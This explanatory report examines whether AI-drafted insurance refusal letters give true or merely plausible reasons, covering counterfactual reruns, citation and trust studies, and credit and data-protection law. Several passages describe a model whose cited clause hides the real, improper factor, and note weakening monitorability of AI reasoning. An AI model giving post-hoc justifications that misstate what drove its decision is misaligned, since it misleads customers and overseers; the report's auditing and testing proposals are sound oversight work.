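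Some tools are available to outsiders. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers and released a public demonstration on an open Qwen model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model's internal components, but they leave to future work how their findings could help determine whether a citation is faithful.

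In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help with safety sooner. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now inform the company's production monitors. But according to Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An insurer should not decide an appeal on their evidence alone.

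Tools for internal inspection are worth developing further. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Rerunning a claim without the note works whether or not the model writes down its reasoning.

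### Cost and the choice of cases

The four versions in the example require 80 runs, which would cost £8 at 10 pence each. A specialist who spends two hours preparing the edits and reading the letters, at £40 an hour, adds £80. Reusing the edits is therefore the cheapest way to test more claims. Software can remove the note from thousands of files, and someone needs to write the reversed clause only once for each edition of the policy.

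The insurer can also begin with a short test, rerunning each selected refusal three times without the note and investigating further if the model pays the claim in any run. If removing the note lowers the refusal rate to 20%, the test catches the effect in 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, of cases. If the note has no effect and the refusal rate stays at 95%, the test raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of cases. If the rate falls only to 70%, the test misses the effect in about a third of cases.

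A random sample is the best way to estimate how common a problem is. If reviewers check 300 random decisions and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The sample should include paid claims, since the model can also approve claims for bad reasons, and customers whose claims are paid are unlikely to complain.

Random samples contain few of the riskiest cases, so the insurer should also check claims that there is reason to suspect. These could include claims with notes about the customer, refusals under clauses that have exceptions, and letters that a handler approved within seconds. Complaints are also useful, but customers who accept a wrong refusal don't make them.

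The insurer has to weight the results when it combines groups. Suppose 500 of 10,000 refusals involve a note on earlier claims. Reviewers test 100 refusals with a note and 100 without, and find that 30 of the first group and 2 of the second depended on an improper factor. Simply adding the groups gives 32 out of 200, or 16%. But refusals with a note make up only 5% of the total, so the estimated overall rate is

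0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%.

Both the 3.4% and the 30% are worth reporting. The 3.4% describes the whole system, and the insurer can use the 30% to decide where to look for customers who may be owed money.

The insurer should also keep a fixed set of old claims, with and without irrelevant details, and rerun it whenever the vendor updates the model. Because these claims don't vary with the weather, it is easier to attribute a change in the results to the model.

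### Who should run the checks

The team that operates the system is best placed to run the frequent automatic checks, because it has the traces and can fix faults quickly, but it also has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Banks deal with this conflict through three "lines of defence". Ren and colleagues apply a version of this to trading agents, in which developers test the system, independent staff validate it, and auditors review it afterwards. They also propose that no firm should approve a stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own account of it.

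An insurer could follow the same pattern. The claims team would run the automatic tests, a separate validation team would choose the random sample and design the edits, and internal audit would repeat some of the reruns. The handler who approved a letter should not review the appeal against it. The validation team should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results, because someone who tries enough edits and reruns can usually find one that supports the answer they want.

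Language models can do some of the checking. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change and must cite those records for every statement in its account. A person still has to decide whether the policy allows the insurer to consider a particular fact.

An insurer that rents a model from an outside vendor can rerun claims but usually can't inspect the parameters, and it can't repeat an old decision once the vendor retires that version. Its contract should guarantee access to old versions for at least as long as customers can appeal. Customers can't run any of these tests themselves, so an independent reviewer needs the power to order them and to see the results for every version, including results that don't support the insurer's case.

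## Do citations and explanations help people catch mistakes?

Most decisions will never reach a reviewer who can rerun the model. A handler spends perhaps two minutes reading the refusal letter before it goes out, and the customer reads it afterwards. Researchers have tested whether explanations and citations help such readers, mainly with members of the public answering factual questions and, more recently, with doctors.

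In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer, while others got links that the software picked at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

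According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. Compared with no citations, relevant ones raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, and the 0.13 increase could easily be due to chance. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to see where it led, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. For the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked the same, so most of the gap between the two increases probably reflects differences between the groups of participants. The firmest result is that a number in brackets slightly raised trust among people who mostly didn't check what it referred to.

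Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Checking may have exposed bad sources, but Ding and colleagues suggest that people check answers they already doubt. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't record whether the answers were correct, so the extra trust may have been deserved. Participants who discovered that a citation was random did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

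### How often do people look at the sources?

Other studies have found similarly little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students checked references most often with ChatGPT, where their hover rate was about 22% and their click rate about 12%. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from 900 US adults and found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

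In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the US, and about 95% said they checked answers some of the time.

People may also check more when someone is watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported a source-clicking rate of 64% among 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT. In their online experiment with 308 people, the rate was 26%, and 189 participants never opened a source. A handler whose job includes checking might open sources more often than any of these groups, so an insurer should measure its own handlers' rate instead of relying on these figures.

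### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Over-reliance usually means accepting a system's wrong answers. An explanation should reduce over-reliance by revealing weak reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their authors had written them to be hard to verify. Each group of 16 people got a different kind of help. The table shows how often they judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict:

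| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Some said they found it convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

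ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and people responded the same way, readers of explanations would be right 84% of the time, and readers of passages 78%. Explanations would look better on average, although their readers would still do worse on the claims the model got wrong. An insurer that employs handlers to catch the model's mistakes needs to know how they perform on those cases.

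The online experiment by Kim and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and sources. Participants answered eight hard questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The sources were real, relevant web pages:

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
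| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong. In those cases, participants who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, and more careful participants may have been more likely to open sources.

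Many people also mistake a justification for a report of how the model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud read ChatGPT's explanations this way, at least in part. One reasoned that a citation means the information came from the cited source, but a post-rationalized citation gives that impression falsely.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task closer to office work. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a language model. The typical times per correct judgement were 46, 33 and 25 seconds, respectively. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%.

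The groups differed much more in how often they accepted an answer. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. If A is accuracy and a is the acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

(0.3 − A + a)/0.6.

The published averages imply that people in the explanation group missed (0.3 − 0.808 + 0.865)/0.6, or about 60%, of the errors. By the same calculation, people caught about 40% of the errors with an explanation, 74% with the full article and 81% with the paragraphs. The instructions had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less, but a refusal letter also argues for one side.

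### Doctors who read the citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that low click rates can't explain, because participants had to judge every citation. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with the cited texts and highlighted sentences. They rated whether each text supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

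Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the cases where either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
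| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. The groups were small, so the true rate behind the 35% could plausibly be from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which citations looked convincing, so doctors already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously. The study had no group without citations, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the citations caused.

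Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that researchers should judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the system to do better, since nobody knows the outcome in advance. By that standard, the doctors were sensible to defer to CORA when a citation seemed to support it, because CORA was right in 121 of those 144 disagreements in the table (84%). They were arguably too reluctant to defer when the citations looked bad, because CORA was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements.

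A doctor can follow a sensible policy and still add little as a check. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA alone was right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors were with its help. Other medical research has also found that showing people the basis for advice doesn't reliably protect them from mistakes. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

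### When is checking cheaper than redoing the work?

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help people make better decisions mainly when they make an answer easier to verify. In their example, finding a way out of a maze can take a long time, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about whether someone will reoffend doesn't allow this kind of check, because the factors can seem sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

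Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit of this kind from the explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, already knowing the results.

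Effort and incentives also affect how much people over-rely on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard enough to make them worth using. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand. It fell when participants could earn a bonus for doing the task properly, whereas a handler with a daily quota of letters has an incentive to rush.

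Suppose a handler must review 100 refusals, 10 of which are wrong. Checking a citation takes two minutes, and redoing a claim takes twenty. The handler checks every citation and redoes only the claims where the citation looks wrong. To keep the example simple, assume that there are no false alarms and that redoing a claim always reveals an error. The last column shows what the handler would catch by skipping the citations and spending the same time redoing random claims:

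| Errors that the citation checks expose | Total time | Errors caught | Errors caught by redoing random claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 360 minutes | 8 | About 2 |
| 1 of 10 | 220 minutes | 1 | About 1 |

Citations save a lot of work if checking them exposes most errors, but none if it exposes only one in ten. They can even let more errors through. If the handler used to redo 30 random claims and catch about three errors, but now only checks the citations and catches one, about two more wrong refusals will go out, even though the handler has read every cited clause.

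Whether citations help people catch mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. A two-minute check will reveal a misquoted clause, but not a missing exception or how the note influenced earlier claims.

The missing exception resembles a variation of Fok and Weld's maze example in which the task is to find the closest of three exits. A path to one exit doesn't prove that the others are further away, but Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to every exit would help. Similarly, the handler would need to see every clause that could restore cover, along with the facts relevant to each.

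### What citations do well

Citations can greatly narrow a search. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given three paragraphs worked faster than those given the whole article, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Citations can also expose a bad answer. Doctors who found no support for CORA's wrong answer nearly always kept their own correct one. CORA was right 93% of the time when most doctors saw support for its answer, but only 66% of the time when most saw none.

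The benefit for customers may be greater, although none of these experiments tested it. A customer told only that "this leak is not covered" has little basis for disputing the decision. If the letter cites clause 4.2, the customer can look it up, read on to clause 4.5 and reply that the leak was hidden behind a kitchen unit. The customer knows facts that the handler doesn't and has money at stake. Click rates among people asking a chatbot about trivia are weak evidence of how carefully someone reads a letter refusing a large claim.

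### Designs that prompt checking

Putting an exact quotation beside each statement is a reasonable start. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted sources that were easy to reach and preferred designs with excerpts, partly because opening links takes effort. Results with retrieved paragraphs suggest that excerpts can work for simple facts. But when answers combined several facts, people with paragraphs did somewhat worse than people with the full article, though the difference could be chance. CORA's highlighted sentences did not prevent doctors from accepting wrong answers. An insurer should therefore show the quotation with a link to the full policy and its exceptions.

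Showing people arguments for both sides reduces over-reliance on AI explanations, but it also makes people less accurate when the explanation is right. When Si and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the cases where its ordinary explanation was wrong. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the cases where it was right, because people had to choose between two arguments that could both sound convincing. ChatGPT also sometimes invented facts to support the false side. An insurer could avoid that problem by having software display the text of exceptions such as clause 4.5 instead of having a model argue for them.

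Software could also point out contradictions in an explanation. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 30% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% if the explanation was consistent. Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, so the idea is promising but not established. Such software would also miss wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

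There is less evidence for confidence labels. Warren and colleagues tested labels and source indicators on 5,151 people. These had small effects on people's impressions of a chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether people caught more errors. In interviews, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked its answer.

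The doctors rated each citation, so requiring people to do that is not enough by itself. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that distinguish a source that proves an answer from one that is only about the same subject. They also recommend reporting separately how well people perform when the system is wrong.

An insurer can test how well its handlers catch mistakes by adding letters with known errors to their queue and stopping those letters before they reach customers. Suppose it plants 20 misquotations and 20 missing exceptions, and handlers catch 18 of the misquotations but only 3 of the missing exceptions. The combined rate of about 53% would hide that handlers are good at comparing quotations but need help finding exceptions.

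## Must an explanation give the real reason, or is a sound justification enough?

A handler who compares the refusal letter with the policy learns whether the insurer can defend the refusal, but not why the model refused the claim. If the leak had been in plain view, the insurer would have owed the customer nothing, so many people would accept the letter even if the note on earlier claims had caused the refusal. But US lenders and firms subject to EU data protection law often have to give the actual reasons for a decision, even when better ones are available.

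### Grounds and causes

A justification is an argument that a decision is right because it follows from a rule and some facts. Even someone who had no part in the decision can write one, and a reader who has the policy and the facts can check it.

A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision. If it cites the note, the model should have been less likely to refuse without the note. Checking this requires evidence about the model as well as the leak.

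Suppose the policy excludes leaks in empty houses, and the insurer discovers during the appeal that the house had stood empty for three months. This fact justifies the refusal but can't have caused it, because nobody had given the model that information. The note may have caused the refusal, but the policy doesn't allow the insurer to refuse a claim because of it.

A customer who asks "Why did you refuse my claim?" may want to know the grounds that justify the refusal or what actually caused it. She can use the grounds to work out whether the insurer owes her money, but she needs the cause to find out whether the insurer treated her like other customers, or what is likely to happen if she claims again.

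### The case for judging the justification

Appeal judges decide whether the law and the evidence support the lower court's published reasons. They don't ask about the trial judge's hunches or moods. This is practical because motives are hard to prove, while a published reason is open to criticism. It also restrains trial judges, who may start from a hunch but must find grounds that would survive an appeal or change the decision. An insurer could get a similar benefit by blocking every refusal whose letter doesn't address clause 4.5. That would stop many wrong refusals of claims for hidden leaks, whatever caused the mistakes.

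Courts don't accept just any justification, however. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on, so its lawyers can't defend the decision later on better grounds. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) went further. The Commerce Secretary had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying it would help enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the evidence before him could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived. US courts rarely question whether an official's stated reason is the real one, and they require strong evidence of bad faith before they do. If removing the note made refusals fall from 19 in 20 to 4 in 20 in a rerun, that would be comparably strong evidence that a letter is incomplete, though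 not that anyone intended to deceive.

People also misreport their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what usually causes it, so an observer could give much the same explanation. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues later found that explanations borrowed from other language models were almost as useful for prediction as a model's own.

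Later researchers thought this went too far. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they acted. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned the stockings experiment. A shopper who compares the pairs from left to right, and keeps the latest one if it seems at least as good, will often end up with the last pair. Position then affects the choice only through comparisons of quality, and quality is the reason the shoppers gave.

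Human reports are therefore imperfect but not worthless. A handler who dislikes customers with many claims might also read "several weeks" as proof of a gradual leak, cite clause 4.2 and sincerely believe that the clause was the reason. This handler's letter to the customer would be no more accurate about the real reason than the model's.

### The Debevoise argument

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton built an argument on this comparison. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) separates five kinds of explainability, which would apply to the refused claim as follows:

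| Kind | What it covers | In the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The steps, and who or what carried them out | The model drafted the refusal and a handler approved it |
| Design | The model's purpose, training and main features | Which model the insurer chose, and why |
| Data | The data used to train and run the model | The claim form, the policy, the plumber's report and the note |
| Rationale | The factors that weighed most heavily | Clause 4.2, the note or both |
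| Model | The internal mechanisms that produced the output | The network's activity as it processed the file |

According to Debevoise, someone refused a mortgage needs to check the information behind the decision, decide whether to appeal and learn how to improve the next application, and knowing the process, the data and the rationale is enough for that. Nobody can supply the equivalent of model explainability for a human decision either. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her, and the members of a hiring committee may disagree about which of a candidate's qualities was decisive. Debevoise concludes that firms can already explain most generative AI decisions as well as people expect human decisions to be explained.

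Debevoise argues persuasively that a customer doesn't need an account of the model's internal mechanisms. But it defines a rationale causally, as the factors that weighed most heavily. A letter that cited clause 4.2 but left out a decisive note would fail Debevoise's own standard, even if the clause justified the refusal.

The article also concedes that a language model's account of why it gave an answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet its closing example assumes that a résumé-scoring tool could report the two factors that weighed most heavily. The article doesn't explain how a firm would get those factors from a language model whose own account it can't trust. The firm could find them by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, so it may well be able to meet the standard, though not by asking the model for a letter.

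The comparison with people can also support a stricter standard for models. An insurer can remove the note from a model's input and run it again as often as it likes, which it can't do with a handler who has already read the note. Accepting the same level of explanation from both would mean ignoring the evidence from these tests. A model may also decide every claim the insurer receives, so its bias could affect more cases than one handler's would.

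### Where a justification falls short

A justification can hide unequal treatment when the rules leave room for judgement. Suppose 200 customers send in equally ambiguous plumbers' reports, and 100 of these customers have a note about earlier claims. The model refuses 80 of the customers with a note and 30 of those without one. All 110 refusal letters cite clause 4.2, and each is defensible because a leak of "several weeks" could count as gradual. A reviewer who reads only the letters will find nothing wrong, because seeing the difference requires comparing the refusals with the claims the model approved.

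If customers from one ethnic group were more likely to have such notes, this would also be a way to discriminate by proxy. The US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can have this effect, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Statistics on outcomes can reveal such a pattern without explanations of individual decisions, but a single refused customer cannot collect those statistics.

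A justification can also mislead the insurer about what will happen next. Suppose managers believe the letters, decide that clause 4.2 is too harsh, and rewrite it to exclude only leaks that have lasted more than six months. They expect refusals to fall. But if the note leads the model to assume that the leak is older than it is, refusals may fall little for customers with notes.

The customer may waste money for the same reason. She reads that her leak was gradual, pays a second plumber £150 for a report that it was sudden, and submits the claim again. The model, which still has the note in its context, refuses again, this time citing poor maintenance. If a handler who hasn't seen the note decides the second claim, it may well succeed with the new report. The real reason matters most to the customer when the same system will decide again, as often happens with loan applications.

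Finally, a model can write a convincing letter for either outcome at almost no cost. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong, and the model produces a convincing letter for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Among refusals with convincing letters, the share that are wrong is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

The reader has learned almost nothing from the letter. If someone checks each letter against the whole policy and the facts, and misses only 20% of the wrong refusals, the share of refusals that are wrong falls to about 2.3%. The protection comes from the check, and a justification is useful because it makes that check possible.

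An insurer can test how far a justification for denying a claim determines the decision by asking the model to also write the best possible letter for paying it. When a leak has been in plain view for months, a handler should be able to reject that second letter quickly, and clause 4.2 then determines what the insurer owes. When the plumber's report is ambiguous, both letters may be defensible. The policy then permits either decision, so the cited grounds can't explain why this customer's claim was denied and another customer's claim with the same report was paid.

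### US credit rules require the factors actually used

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

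The lender must disclose the actual factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". The rule requires such a reason because it is true, even though it may do little to justify the decision. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The required disclosure is close to what Debevoise calls rationale explainability.

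For scoring systems, the comments describe an acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |

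In this invented case, the lender would give payment history as the main reason, followed by length of residence. The method works because a scorecard assigns known points to each factor. A language model that reads a file and recommends a refusal assigns no such points, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's influence another way, such as with counterfactual tests.

The comments have a separate rule for decisions based on judgement, which requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it isn't a person and doesn't produce a scorecard. It would defeat the purpose of the rule if a lender could argue that the model "considered" everything in its context and so take a reason from any document there. The lender could then cite a minor factor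 and leave out the decisive one.

Lenders can't avoid the duty by using a standard form either. According to comments on the sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender actually used a different one.

These requirements remain in force after several recent changes. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. This removed its guidance on how the rule applies to algorithms, but not the rule itself. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* list the same three main changes: the amendments removed references to disparate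 impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither lists a change to the duty to state reasons.

The amendments may make that duty more important. Disparate impact claims allow people to challenge a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group, whatever the lender's reasons. If those claims are unavailable, an applicant generally has to show that the lender treated her differently because of a protected characteristic, so the lender's actual reason becomes central evidence. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new interpretation.

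None of this applies to the refused water-damage claim, because Regulation B covers credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices for some adverse insurance decisions, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. But that requirement is mainly for decisions about selling and pricing insurance, and a note from the insurer's own files would be unlikely to trigger it.

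### "Actually applied" in EU law

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, so its explanation contradicted the actual decision.

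In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one rather than give a plausible account of some other calculation.

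The Court connected this right to the right to contest a decision. People can't contest an automated decision effectively if they don't understand what led to it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A firm isn't exempt from the duty to explain because its system is complicated.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. After the reruns, the insurer could say, "The system nearly always refused when the note on your earlier claims was included, and usually approved when it was removed." This is easy to understand, and the insurer can establish it without describing the network's internal mechanisms.

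CK would still find it hard to verify such an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to CK and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check for consistency. The Court of Justice didn't adopt that list as a general minimum. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets because each case needs its own assessment.

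The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the insurer might argue that it doesn't apply because a handler made the final decision. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score. A handler who approves nearly every refusal within two minutes may not be enough to exempt the insurer.

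### Duties to explain and duties to keep records

A firm may owe a customer an explanation, owe a regulator good records, or both. The main rules treat these duties separately:

| Rule | What the firm must explain | What the firm must keep |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The application and the recorded information used to evaluate it, usually for 25 months |
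| EU GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | No specific log of each run |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Automatically generated logs, for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For most of these systems, it describes what the logs should help people do, such as identify risks and monitor operation, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to retain the logs they control. A firm could comply with both articles and still be unable to tell whether a note or a clause had led to a refusal.

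Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't contain the words "actually applied", so an insurer might argue that clause 4.2 was a main element because it justified the refusal. But a court could well follow C-203/22 and ask what really produced the refusal. The water-damage claim would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not deciding household claims.

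These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for listed high-risk systems, including those on logs, until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a firm should check its date separately in the amended text.

Colorado's approach falls between requiring records and requiring reasons. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct errors. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

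A duty like Colorado's would help the refused customer where a letter of reasons might not. If the insurer had to list all the data in the model's context, the list would include the note even though the model never mentioned it. The customer could then ask why the note was there, but couldn't tell from the list whether it had affected the decision.

### Supervisors' rules for AI models

Bank supervisors have their own expectations of how firms manage models, separate from what firms owe customers. On 17 April 2026, US banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers the development, testing, validation and monitoring of models, but excludes generative and agentic AI as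 "novel and rapidly evolving". It is unenforceable, and the agencies don't intend to criticise banks for failing to follow it. They planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

This guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that a bank uses to refuse loans, but Regulation B still requires the bank to give applicants the actual reasons for the refusal, not just a plausible explanation.

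In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", its term for AI in general (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions and has a section on documentation and auditability. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal obligations unchanged. The framework also warns that the opacity of AI can make an outcome harder to explain.

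Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Applicants already have a right to specific reasons, so the audits might add more than the guarantee would. An auditor with access to the model could test whether a stated reason is false, which an applicant usually can't tell.

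Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It would apply to the insurer in the example if the company were federally regulated there. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, noted in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. Good compliance should make it easier for an insurer to investigate the refused claim, but the guideline doesn't itself give the customer a right to the results.

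### When the firm that must explain lacks the records

An insurer often buys its claims software from one company, which rents a language model from another. Piernot and Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the prompt, retrieved documents, model version or settings that shaped the result.

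Suppose the claims software automatically adds a customer's history to every prompt, but the insurer logs only the claim form and the resulting letter. Nobody at the insurer knows that the note from her history was in the prompt, so nobody thinks to test its effect. The vendor could run the test, but it has no duty to the customer and may not know that she has complained.

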